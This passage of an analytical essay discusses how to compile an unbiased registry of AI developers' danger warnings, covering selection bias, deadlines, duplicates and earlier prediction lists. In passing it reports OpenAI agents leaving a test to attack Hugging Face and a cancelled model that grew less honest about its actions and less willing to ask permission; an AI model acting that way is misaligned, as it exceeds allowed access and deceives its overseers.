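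The correction is to count an entry only after its deadline has passed. If a warning comes true early, compilers should record the date at once but leave the entry out of the percentage until the deadline passes. A warning with no deadline should stay out of the percentage permanently, because it could never count as a miss.

The same problem affects tests of AI forecasting systems. To avoid waiting for events, researchers often give a model old questions that have already resolved. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined a set of questions that had all resolved by January 2024, including one that asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a "yes" could have settled that question twelve years early, so a model could infer the answer from the fact that the question had resolved. At least 3.8% of the questions in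 that set had resolved early, and in another set at least 10% were trivial for the same reason. Paleka, Goel and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test.

Journalists make the mistake in both directions. In May 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could wipe out about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. It is doubtful whether job losses meet the sample rule's definition of serious harm, but the forecast is a good example because people have already judged it. In July 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the economist, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market. But McCrory was describing the labor market in 2026, and Amodei's deadline is May 2030.

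Someone who wanted to show that the prediction was already coming true could instead cite *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This is evidence about the direction of change, but the fall is still far short of half of all entry-level jobs.

Judgments of a danger claim can change quickly, as they did with Anthropic's warnings about its Mythos models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on March 29 that the company was privately telling officials that its unreleased model made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026". In April, Anthropic gave the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. By mid-May the scare was "officially over", according to the blog essay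 *The Drill*. Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), its June 11 review of the public evidence, that the models' abilities were more than hype.

Two weeks later, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, treated the matter as confirmed by the American government because Mythos had found flaws in classified systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, made clear that no outsider had broken in. The test was evidence that Mythos could find flaws, but Anthropic's reported warning was about attacks, and the period it covers runs to December 31, 2026.

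The warning's phrase "much more likely" compares two probabilities, so neither one large attack nor a quiet year would settle whether the warning was right. Compilers would need to define a large-scale attack and count those in earlier years for comparison. They would also need a public statement from Anthropic, since Axios was paraphrasing a private one.

### Bold claims and easy ones

A claim that something dramatic could happen within months gets more attention than a cautious claim about the next decade. News organizations summarized Amodei's September 2026 essay differently. The summary of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* featured his warning that rogue agents could take over the internet "in as little as six months". The summary of PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) instead featured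 his conditional argument that an extra year or two of work on safety could greatly reduce the risk. A compiler who read only the PBS summary would miss the six-month deadline.

A day later, Ma's (2026) article, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, ran under a headline with the claim that "something terrifying could happen in a matter of months". The headline turned a milder forecast about capabilities into one about an event. In the quotation in the article's summary, the speaker expected the capabilities of AI systems to be "quite scary" in the next six months to a year.

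This bias usually makes developers look more alarmed and less accurate. An event is less likely to happen within six months than within six years, so a collection of short-term warnings should contain more failures than a complete collection. Even a complete registry has this problem at first, because claims with the shortest deadlines come due first. Amodei's warning about swarms will be due in September 2027, while Evan Hubinger's ten-year estimate of extinction risk can't be due before 2036. Compilers can correct for this by reporting results separately for short and long windows. They should also publish the number of claims not yet due and the number with no deadline.

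Some claims are easier to check than others, which creates a related bias that can favor developers. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws. To test this, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

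Finding flaws was harder to assess because no available benchmark was difficult enough to separate the best models. Companies' reports of serious flaws had risen steeply, but the companies were also spending far more on looking for them, so earlier models might have found many of the same ones. A compiler who kept only the part of Anthropic's claim with a clear answer would record one claim and one hit. The other part should stay in the registry, marked as not yet possible to judge, and compilers should publish the number of such entries beside every hit rate.

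### Repetition in the press

News articles also repeat well-known warnings long after they were first made. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026), published on November 3, reported in the present tense that AI could disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The forecast matches the one Amodei gave in May 2025. A compiler who relied on the article's date would set the deadline at November 2031, eighteen months too late, and might enter the same warning twice.

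Duplicate entries can change the hit rate considerably. Suppose five of ten warnings came true, but one of the failures appears in the list under eleven different dates. The list then has 20 entries but still 5 hits, so the hit rate falls from 50% to 25%. Duplicates of a warning that came true would raise it.

Social media also affects whose warnings people see. Amodei said that sensational accounts helped the least sensible voices become prominent in 2023 and 2024. If he was right, a list drawn from the most widely shared posts of those years would contain too many weak warnings, perhaps many from people who had never worked for a developer.

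Media coverage of a warning might also affect the outcome by giving someone the idea of causing the harm. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI reported that when it looked for misuse of GPT-2, it found some people discussing the idea, and it attributed this to media attention.

Compilers can avoid most of these problems by searching the source pool instead of the news and by tracing every press report to the original statement. Recording how many news reports each claim received would also help. If heavily covered claims fail more often than obscure ones, the difference will show readers how much the famous examples overstate the failure rate.

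### Compilers with something at stake

Almost everyone who would volunteer to compile a registry already has a view about what it should show. Developers and their investors would like their warnings to look honest and their reassurances to look sound. Critics may also have reputations to defend. Marcus, for example, described the Hugging Face attack as "exactly the nightmare I have been warning about for the last three years".

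A compiler can bias the registry without inventing anything, simply by choosing whom to attribute a claim to. The original GPT-2 announcement lists seven authors, including Amodei and Jack Clark, who both later co-founded Anthropic. A critic of Anthropic could reasonably list it as an early false alarm by the company's founders, and a defender could just as reasonably list it under OpenAI. A rule written in advance can settle this by attributing each claim to the speaker's employer at the time and naming the authors beneath it.

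A compiler has even more freedom in choosing which opinions about Mythos to quote. Someone who wanted to vindicate Anthropic could quote Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. The lead maintainer of curl, a heavily audited code library in which the model found one minor flaw, would better suit someone who wanted to embarrass the company. He saw "no evidence" that the model did notably better than earlier tools. Both described their own experience accurately, and Epoch AI included both in its review.

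Skeptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests, but some of those tests used an early version of Mythos that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. Some of the disagreement therefore arose without bad faith, from differences between versions. An entry about a model should name the exact version.

A registry can benefit from its compilers' opinions if they disagree. For example, one might think that developers exaggerate the dangers, and another that they play them down. The compilers should first agree on the source pool and the inclusion rule, then search separately, so that each has a motive to find claims the other would rather leave out. Where they can't agree on an entry, they should publish both opinions. This does little about the biases they share, since both may still find a prediction of human extinction more interesting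 than a paragraph about phishing.

### Choosing claims after the outcome

Knowing how events turned out affects which claims compilers choose and how they word the tests. Higgins (2026) writes in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that many people took the attack as proof of technology companies' warnings. He disagreed, arguing that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that the agents had followed a logical path to an outside server. Whoever is right, a registry needs to record which specific warning came true, because a general warning about powerful models fits almost any incident after the fact.

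After the attack, Barry (2026) wrote in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and benchmarks had led Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. Epoch AI's June review partly supports this. It warned that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. This dated warning was about what attackers could do with a model. It didn't predict that agents would leave a test and attack another company on their own, though a compiler in December 2026 might easily read that into it.

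Language models have the same weakness when they select or write claims. Paleka and colleagues studied questions that models had generated from news articles and worded as if asked before the events. News coverage favors things that happened, and many of the questions were absurdly specific. One was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. They subjectively estimated that more than 90% of the questions in that set were of this kind. The wording also gave away answers, since even simple programs could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions.

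Compilers could use that last finding as a check by asking someone who doesn't know the outcomes to guess, from the wording of each entry, which claims came true. If the guesses are suspiciously accurate, knowledge of the outcomes has probably influenced the tests. The check isn't conclusive, because some claims are easier to predict than others for legitimate reasons.

Later events also affect search engine results, even when compilers restrict the dates. In a search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018, Paleka and colleagues got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. Another search returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Someone who searches today for what developers said about AI agents in 2025 will likewise first see whatever later became important.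 Reading every document in the pool avoids the ranking. Where that is impossible, a plain word search of archived copies is safer than a modern search engine.

A language model can help select statements if it is old enough. Developers publish a "knowledge cutoff", the date when a model's training data supposedly ends, but Paleka and colleagues warn against relying on it. They told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, and it then gave the correct date of a mid-November meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. It may have guessed, since the press had discussed the visit in October. The release date is a more reliable limit. To select statements about rogue agents, compilers could use a downloadable model released before July 2026 and run it without internet access.

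It is harder to find people who haven't heard of the Hugging Face attack. Compilers can still conceal a good deal from their coders by dividing up the work:

1. One person cuts passages from the documents, removes names and dates, and mixes passages about dangers that arose with passages about dangers that didn't.
2. A second person applies the inclusion rule and marks any passage that he or she recognizes.
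3. A third person, who took no part in the selection, decides how each claim turned out.

The compilers can then calculate the results with and without the recognized passages. A large difference would suggest that knowledge of the outcome had affected the selection.

### Warnings that prevented the harm

A warning can appear false because people acted on it. If a company hears that its software is vulnerable and repairs it, the attack may never come, and a simple count will include the warning as a false alarm. This bias lowers the apparent hit rate, especially for the warnings that people took most seriously.

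Mythos may turn out to be such a case. Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners and more than 40 other organizations, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws made public by 21 notable organizations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Attackers can't use a flaw once everyone has installed the repair, so if 2026 ends without a wave of large attacks, the repairs may be part of the reason.

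OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is another case. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reported that the model had got worse at being honest about its actions and at asking permission before acting. Because OpenAI cancelled the release, nobody will find out how the model would have affected the public. If someone at OpenAI had predicted harm to users after the planned October release, compilers couldn't fairly call that prediction wrong.

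But a developer could excuse every failed warning by saying that someone acted in time to prevent the harm. Compilers should accept this explanation only with evidence that someone took a specific step between the warning and its deadline, and that the step could have stopped the harm. They should also look for cases where nobody took that step. For example, if similar unrepaired software also escaped attack, the repairs are a poor explanation.

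GPT-2 offers this kind of comparison. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced the model, and in November it published the full version. Withholding the model can't directly explain a lack of misuse after the full release, though the gradual release may have helped prevent misuse indirectly by giving researchers time to study the risks.

Compilers often won't be able to tell whether a precaution worked, so they should show how much the hit rate depends on the answer. Suppose that 9 of the 20 warnings in the earlier example came true, and that precautions may have prevented the harm in 3 of the other 11. The hit rate is 45% if those three count as misses, 53% if they are left out, and 60% if they count as hits. This problem is smaller for warnings about capabilities, because testers can often check what a model can do even if its developer never releases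 it.

### Searching everything, or a random part of it

Compilers can correct several of these biases by reading every document in the source pool and applying a rule they wrote beforehand. Claims are then no longer included because they are famous, bold or convenient. Safety frameworks, system cards and share-offering filings are few enough for a small team to read in full.

There are too many interviews and staff posts to read in full, so compilers need to take a random sample. Suppose the pool contains 2,000 of them and the team can read 200. The team first publishes its sampling method, so that nobody can redraw until they get a sample they like. It then numbers all 2,000 and uses a computer to draw 200 at random. Each claim in the sample represents about ten in the pool, so compilers must give it a weight of about ten if they combine the sample with documents they read in full.

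A sample gives a less precise answer than a full search. If it yields 100 claims that are due, of which 30 came true, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 21% and 39%. The range should be somewhat wider if claims from the same interview tend to succeed or fail together. The 12.5% from the remembered list is well outside that range. Randomly sampling four times as many claims would halve the margin of error, but adding more claims from memory would not correct the remembered list's bias.

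Neither method can find claims outside the pool of sources. If a company's podcast isn't on the list, the claims made on it will be missing, however carefully the compilers search the other sources.

### What did both compilers miss?

Two compilers who search separately can estimate how many claims escaped them both. Suppose that one lists 40 claims and the other 30, and that 20 claims appear on both lists. Between them they have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50. The second compiler found 20 of the first one's 40 claims, or half. If the second compiler finds half of all claims, then the 30 on that list are half of the total:

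estimated total = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

About 10 claims were therefore missed by both. Biologists use the same calculation, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, to count fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in the next.

The method assumes that a claim on the first list is no more likely than any other claim to be on the second. Famous claims break this assumption, because both compilers remember them. Suppose that 16 of the claims are famous and that both lists include all of them. Without those, the first list has 24 claims and the second has 14, with only 4 in common. The estimate for the less famous claims is then (24 × 14) ÷ 4 = 84. Adding the 16 famous ones gives a total of 100, so the estimated number of missed claims rises from 10 to 50, even though the lists haven't changed.

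The claims that a registry's compilers miss could easily change its hit rate, the share of claims that came true. If 10 of the 50 claims they found came true, and so did 20 of another 50 they missed, the registry would show a hit rate of 20% when the true rate was 30%.

Compilers can reduce the error by making separate estimates for claims with a lot of press coverage and claims with little, as in the example. The estimate can also come out too high if the compilers record too little overlap. This may happen because they have opposed views and each finds mostly the claims that suit them, or because they fail to notice that two differently worded entries are the same claim.

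A random sample is a better check. A third person could thoroughly search some randomly chosen documents and count how many of the claims there the first two people had found. If the search turns up 20 claims and only 10 are on at least one of the two lists, the lists cover about half of all claims. Since the lists contain 50 claims between them, the estimated total is again about 100. This also works for obscure claims, because the documents are chosen at random.

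### Reporting more than one result

Even honest compilers can reasonably disagree about how to count claims. They have to decide whether to include hedged warnings and claims that only one of two coders accepted, whether to count by claim or by statement, and how to treat implied dangers and warnings that may have prevented the harm. With two options for each of these five choices, there are 32 ways to calculate the hit rate.

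If compilers saw the results of all 32 versions before choosing, they could pick the one they liked and still defend every step. They should therefore name one version as the main result before any outcomes are known, and publish the others beside it. Suppose the main result is 45% and the rest range from 38% to 52%. Readers could safely reject the idea that nearly all warnings fail, but they couldn't tell whether more than half do.

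The same table would show which choices matter. If the results vary mostly because of how hedged warnings are counted, people who disagree about developers' records can argue about how to treat the word "could". If the results hardly change, a critic of one rule would need to show that a different rule would change them.

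## What have earlier compilations shown?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a list that covers only developers' danger claims and records each one before its outcome is known. Campaigners, bloggers, investors and academics have made lists that are similar in some ways, but these compilers disagree sharply about how well people predict AI. Much of the disagreement comes from how they chose the predictions.

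### Lists of contradictions and failures

The closest list in subject is *Artificial Guarantees*, by ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on powerful AI. It collects inconsistent statements and broken promises by major AI companies and their leaders. One item pairs Amodei's warning that AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years with Anthropic's lobbying against the enforcement of AI safety standards in California. Another pairs Altman's remark that AI gone wrong could mean "lights out for all of us" with his later view that artificial general intelligence will "change the world much less than we think".

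ControlAI doesn't ask whether the warnings came true. Amodei's warnings could prove right whatever Anthropic lobbied for, and Altman may have changed his mind. ControlAI lists a statement only if it conflicts with something else, so the list can't show how often companies contradict themselves. A company that kept 99 promises and broke one would look the same as one that broke the only promise it made. The "lights out" remark also appears in more than one pair, so counting pairs would count it more than once. Compilers of a registry could still use the list to find original statements, which they would need to check because ControlAI paraphrases many of them.

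Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* includes only failures. It lists 44 predictions about AI and automation that 30 people made between 1950 and 2025. To be included, each prediction needed a well-known author, a checkable claim, a deadline that had passed by August 28, 2026, and a later assessment that Keenable could cite. Elon Musk made six of the 44, Eliezer Yudkowsky three, and Amodei and Altman two each.

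Such a list includes only failed predictions, so its success rate is always zero. According to its headline, "the loudest forecasters missed again and again", but people who make many predictions usually get many wrong. To judge Musk's record, a reader would need to know how many of his other predictions came true.

All but two of the 44 predictions expected AI to advance faster than it did. The rule about deadlines tilts the list toward such predictions, so this count isn't strong evidence that people overestimate AI. A 2024 prediction that AI would need until 2054 to do something it did in 2026 would be badly wrong, but it wouldn't qualify for the list because its deadline is still 28 years off.

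Keenable is open about its weak entries. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave probabilities for several dates, and Keenable graded the earliest date he considered plausible. The chess player David Levy won his original 1978 bet against computers and is listed for later extensions that he lost. Keenable counts Amodei's forecast about code as two failures, one for 90% of code and one for essentially all of it, because later estimates at major companies were around 25–30%. This reads the forecast as covering more than Anthropic's own code. If it covered only Anthropic's code, it probably came true some months late.

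### The loudest predictions

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) holds only 12 forecasts, despite its title, because the site logs "the loudest public predictions about AI". By August 15, 2026, it had settled five and counted one as a hit, a rate of 20%. The site does much of what a registry should. It links to archived copies of its evidence, states how it grades each forecast, keeps a dated history of changes and leaves open forecasts out of the percentage. Two language models check verdicts blind. But two of the five verdicts have problems that good record-keeping can't fix.

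One entry is for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The site tested whether AI had reduced the demand for radiologists, or their number, by about 2021. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, so the site recorded a miss. Hinton's advice was bad, but he forecast how well AI would read scans, which a headcount doesn't measure. The site created the entry in June 2026, when it was already clear that radiologists still had jobs.

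The other is the only hit, which credits Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It comes from a public disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Yudkowsky deserves credit for the higher number, but giving something a 16% chance is not predicting that it will happen. If the site counts such forecasts as hits when the event occurs, it should also count them as misses when it doesn't, and a well-calibrated forecaster would then be marked wrong on about five out of six forecasts made at 16%.

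The AI Prophecy Index (2025) covers fewer people in more depth. It tracks 56 predictions: 22 by the researcher Carl Shulman, 22 by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and 12 by Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR. Some are danger claims. Aschenbrenner, for example, expected key breakthroughs to leak to the Chinese Communist Party by mid-to-late 2026. Others aren't predictions. One is that no major AI company has committed a set amount of its computing power or labor to alignment for the period when AI automates research. The compilers judged that its core claim held, but it described the present, so it can't be used to judge foresight. They used AI to help with the assessments and tell readers to check the sources before relying on an assessment.

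These lists also overlap. Amodei's code forecast and Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 appear on Keenable's list, AI Forecast Ledger's, and a third by Jessica Taylor. Anyone who merged the three without removing duplicates would count each of these famous misses three times.

### Too fast or too slow?

Taylor, who writes on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, grades old AI predictions every year and collects new ones. She calls the result a convenience sample and says she prefers specific, near-term predictions because she can evaluate them sooner. In the edition covering 2025, she graded 11 predictions and judged one correct, one partly correct and nine false, though she hedged some of those verdicts. Eight of the nine false predictions overestimated AI. The ninth was her own guess from 2023 that AI would still fail at a certain kind of word puzzle.

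Taylor warned readers about the selection, since people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to think that AI will soon be impressive. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI timeline predictions are we getting better* similarly suggested that analysts separate predictions that people volunteered from those given in response to a survey. Taylor didn't mention that five of the 11 predictions were made during 2025 about 2025, so she could have known how they turned out when she chose them.

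Only one of the 11 was a danger claim from someone with a background at a developer. Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI in 2024, wrote in 2025 that AI capabilities that could cause billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths seemed likely to arrive that year. Taylor graded this "likely false" because she saw no strong indication that it was true. Her short explanation doesn't make clear whether she was looking for the capability or for an actual disaster. Brundage was writing about the capability, so a year without a disaster couldn't show whether he was right.

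Readers also caught mistakes in the list. Taylor had given a deadline of 2035 to a forecast by the research group Forethought that a century of technological progress could happen in ten years. Taylor replaced the entry after one reader pointed out that the ten years would start only once AI had become powerful enough. Another reader, whose own prediction she had listed among those still to come, told her that it ran until February 2026 and that her quotation had left out his probability of about 75%.

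In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about an overlapping period. He compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by AI researchers, the public, superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and himself. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most people expected. AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

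Taylor collected predictions from people who chose to say something striking, while many of Todd's came from surveys and a forecasting panel that asked all participants the same questions, whether or not they had anything striking to say. Taylor also finished around the end of 2025, before some of the progress that Todd counted.

A list of missed deadlines includes forecasts that were too early but leaves out those that were too late, even if they were further off. Taylor's list includes a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor graded it false. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median estimate for such a feat was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium problems, found by its AI agents. McLau's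 forecast was nine months too early, and the survey median was about 28 years too late.

Todd's method is also biased, because he published in October and many of the forecasts ran to the end of December. When he wrote, those forecasts could be proven too low but not yet too high. The gap on FrontierMath is too large for this bias to matter, but Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, which he thought might be too optimistic, was still unresolved.

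He also had a stake in the result. In a March 2025 article, he had argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company leaders' hype. A finding that almost everyone underestimated AI supports that article. To his credit, he marked several of its numbers as too slow and called his 7% estimate for a Millennium-type result by the end of 2027 "woefully off".

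Todd's most relevant finding for a registry is that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He wrote that anyone who had expected their six-month forecasts to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Amodei's code forecast fits this rule, since Greenblatt guessed that a reasonable version would come true after nine to 15 months. But leaders mostly choose what to predict and when, so their record isn't directly comparable with that of a panel answering set questions, or with the survey run by the website AI Digest, which also used them. Todd was also grading forecasts of progress, and a developer could be right about how fast AI improves but wrong about the harm it will do.

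### Two lists that count everything

The authors of the State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, end each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. A year later they grade every one as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a short justification. They never edit the original wording. Through the 2026 edition they had graded 69 predictions:

| | Hits | Partials | Misses | Success rate |
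|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 69, partials as misses | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% |
| All 69, partials as half a hit | 33 | 13 | 23 | 57% |
| All 69, partials as hits | 33 | 13 | 23 | 67% |
| The 10 from 2025, partials as misses | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% |
| The 10 from 2025, partials as hits | 2 | 5 | 3 | 70% |

This is the best-designed of the AI lists. It records every prediction in advance with the same deadline and counts them all, so failures can't be left out. However, its compilers grade their own predictions, and they advise readers to be suspicious of those graded partly correct. Half of the 2025 predictions received that grade, so the result for that year depends largely on how generous the grading was.

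The authors also explain why a success rate of about 50% isn't the same as a coin toss. Most of their predictions are of unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. Someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score better but tell readers very little. Several of the predictions they marked as misses were just early. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. They defend the verdict by arguing that it must be possible for a forecast to be wrong about timing.

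A registry of danger claims could copy this compilation's format but not its results, because only three of the predictions graded up to July 2026 were listed under safety, and these came from observers, not developers. Two of the three were hits. The topic table also adds up to 57 predictions, although 59 had been graded, and omits one hit and one miss. Readers can find this small error only because the totals are published.

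The other complete list covers a single critic, Gary Marcus. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt extracted 2,218 testable claims from all 474 posts that Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT processed the posts separately, and davegoldblatt reconciled the results and scored the claims against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. He concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and that Marcus's best work was specific and technical.

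Because davegoldblatt read every post, he avoided choosing between famous hits and famous misses. The same method would work for any developer whose leaders publish their essays in one place. But critics in a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage pointed out that nobody had checked the verdicts by hand. One critic objected that the ChatGPT process relied on AI companies' own documents, which are unlikely to confirm criticism of those companies. davegoldblatt replied that the published figures came from the Claude process, which used the model's judgment and had no published table of evidence. He called it a real weakness that a language model was scoring claims about language models.

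davegoldblatt invited readers to spot-check the data, and one refused, saying he should have done this work himself. Checking a random sample would have been a reasonable compromise. Two people could check 100 of the 2,218 verdicts in a few days, and the share they disagreed with would give a rough idea of how reliable the rest were.

Counting every claim also gives equal weight to claims that differ greatly in importance and difficulty. Another participant in the discussion complained that Marcus makes obvious points, such as that language models make mistakes, and attaches them to grand predictions of collapse that nobody can test. If so, a high success rate could come mostly from the easy claims. Marcus also averaged nearly five testable claims per post, so any point he made every month would count dozens of times unless the models merged the repeats. Verdicts on what AI can't do also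 go out of date. A claim about the limits of AI in mathematics that was true in March 2026 may no longer have been true by the end of September.

### A mistake in a spreadsheet

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first large study of this kind. Armstrong and Sotala, who both worked on the risks of AI, used a database of 257 predictions from the 1950s onwards. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, had built the database through a systematic literature search. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for AI that could match human thinking. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these to a single median date and compared them.

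"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reported that experts contradicted one another, that the most common prediction was for AI in 15 to 25 years, and that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had failed. The similarity between experts and non-experts suggested that knowing about AI did not help people predict it.

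Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of expert and non-expert predictions was based on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public database had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column recording how each person had arrived at a prediction. They treated the 62 predictions labelled "expert authority" as the experts' and the other 33 as everyone else's, but the label apparently covered both experts who relied on their intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

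Armstrong then divided the predictions by the speaker's actual field:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ a lot, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". People who had chosen to work on human-level AI expected it soonest, as one would expect if optimism about a goal leads people to pursue it. The same could be true of developers, since someone who thought powerful AI was a century away would have little reason to found a company to build it.

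Grace found the error after four years, and could do so only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data. A registry will have many columns that are easy to misread in the same way. For example, if "executive" could mean either the speaker's job or the kind of document, someone will eventually compare the wrong groups. Each column needs a written definition and a few worked examples.

Another problem was that the database counted a whole survey as one prediction. In the early 1970s the British researcher Donald Michie asked computer scientists when they expected human-level AI. His survey covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980, and it suggests that most respondents didn't expect it by 2014. The known public predictions from those years gave dates that have long passed, so a reader who counts entries rather than people will conclude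 that early AI researchers were wildly overconfident, when the survey suggests that a few were but most were more cautious.

AI Impacts, Grace's research group, later found that voluntary public statements gave dates for human-level AI roughly a decade earlier than surveys did. It also noted that when predictions span about a century, many must be wrong, though the whole set may still be informative. Posts by developers' staff may be skewed in the same way as other voluntary statements, and a survey of all employees would be a useful check if a developer allowed one.

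### How could one list be 86% and 7% accurate?

Graders can reach very different results even with a fixed list. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur, wrote that of 147 predictions Kurzweil had made since the 1990s, 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off, for a total of 86%. Dan Luu graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited, using an archived version from the time of the article, and got 7%.

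Without the 12 doubtful cases, Diamandis's figure would still be 78%, so generosity towards near misses doesn't explain the gap. The two men must have disagreed about what the predictions meant or what counted as coming true. Luu thought Kurzweil habitually rounded facts up in his own favor. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, but Luu put the worldwide figure at 0.3 years and the American one at 0.2. A grader with the same habit would find many more hits. Even a complete list and a perfect archive won't prevent a dispute like this if compilers can't agree on a test before they see the outcome.

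To avoid picking favorites, Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and found that all of them had poor records. He then added better predictors from memory to compare their methods, and acknowledged that this could introduce biases. His finding that accurate predictors tend to have deep knowledge of their subject therefore rests partly on people he already remembered as accurate. He avoided reading other evaluations until he had nearly finished, so they didn't influence his grades.

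Luu's results also show why success rates need some measure of difficulty. He scored the economist Bryan Caplan at 100%, and explained that Caplan mostly makes very conservative predictions and bets against other people's bad ones. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%, though Luu considered his general picture of the future quite accurate. A developer could match Caplan's record by warning only of things that were almost certain to happen.

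Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, tried to deal directly with the difficulty of predictions. In 2022 it scored the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, using the method that Spicer later tried to automate. A co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned the work. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and skeptics had replied that nobody can predict the distant future. He wanted to know whether past attempts had really been so bad.

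He chose the three writers because he vaguely remembered that people called them the "Big Three" of science fiction. They were famous for their stories rather than for the accuracy of their predictions, and Arb left the stories out. In about eight weeks, its staff gathered 475 files covering about a third of the writers' nonfiction and searched them with software and by hand. They found hundreds of predictions, nearly all for at least 30 years ahead. Contractors scored each prediction for accuracy and rated its difficulty on a five-point scale, from things already generally known to things that no existing trend suggested.

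Asimov got about half of his predictions right, including some hard ones. Clarke's rate was similar, but his successes were less impressive, and Heinlein's rate was closer to 35%. The man who commissioned the work called the overall record "fine". His position gave him a reason to prefer that answer, though he published the unflattering results for Heinlein. Arb also offered readers $5 for every cell in its spreadsheet that it changed because of their criticism.

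The difficulty scores are worth copying but open to dispute. After the difficulty score of one of Clarke's predictions fell to three out of five, the commissioner disagreed and still considered the prediction impressive. A grader in 2022 can't easily forget which of the writers' ideas have since become familiar. A registry can avoid some of these problems by asking several people, on the day each claim is recorded, to rate how surprising it would be if true, before anyone knows whether it is.

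### What complete collections found outside AI

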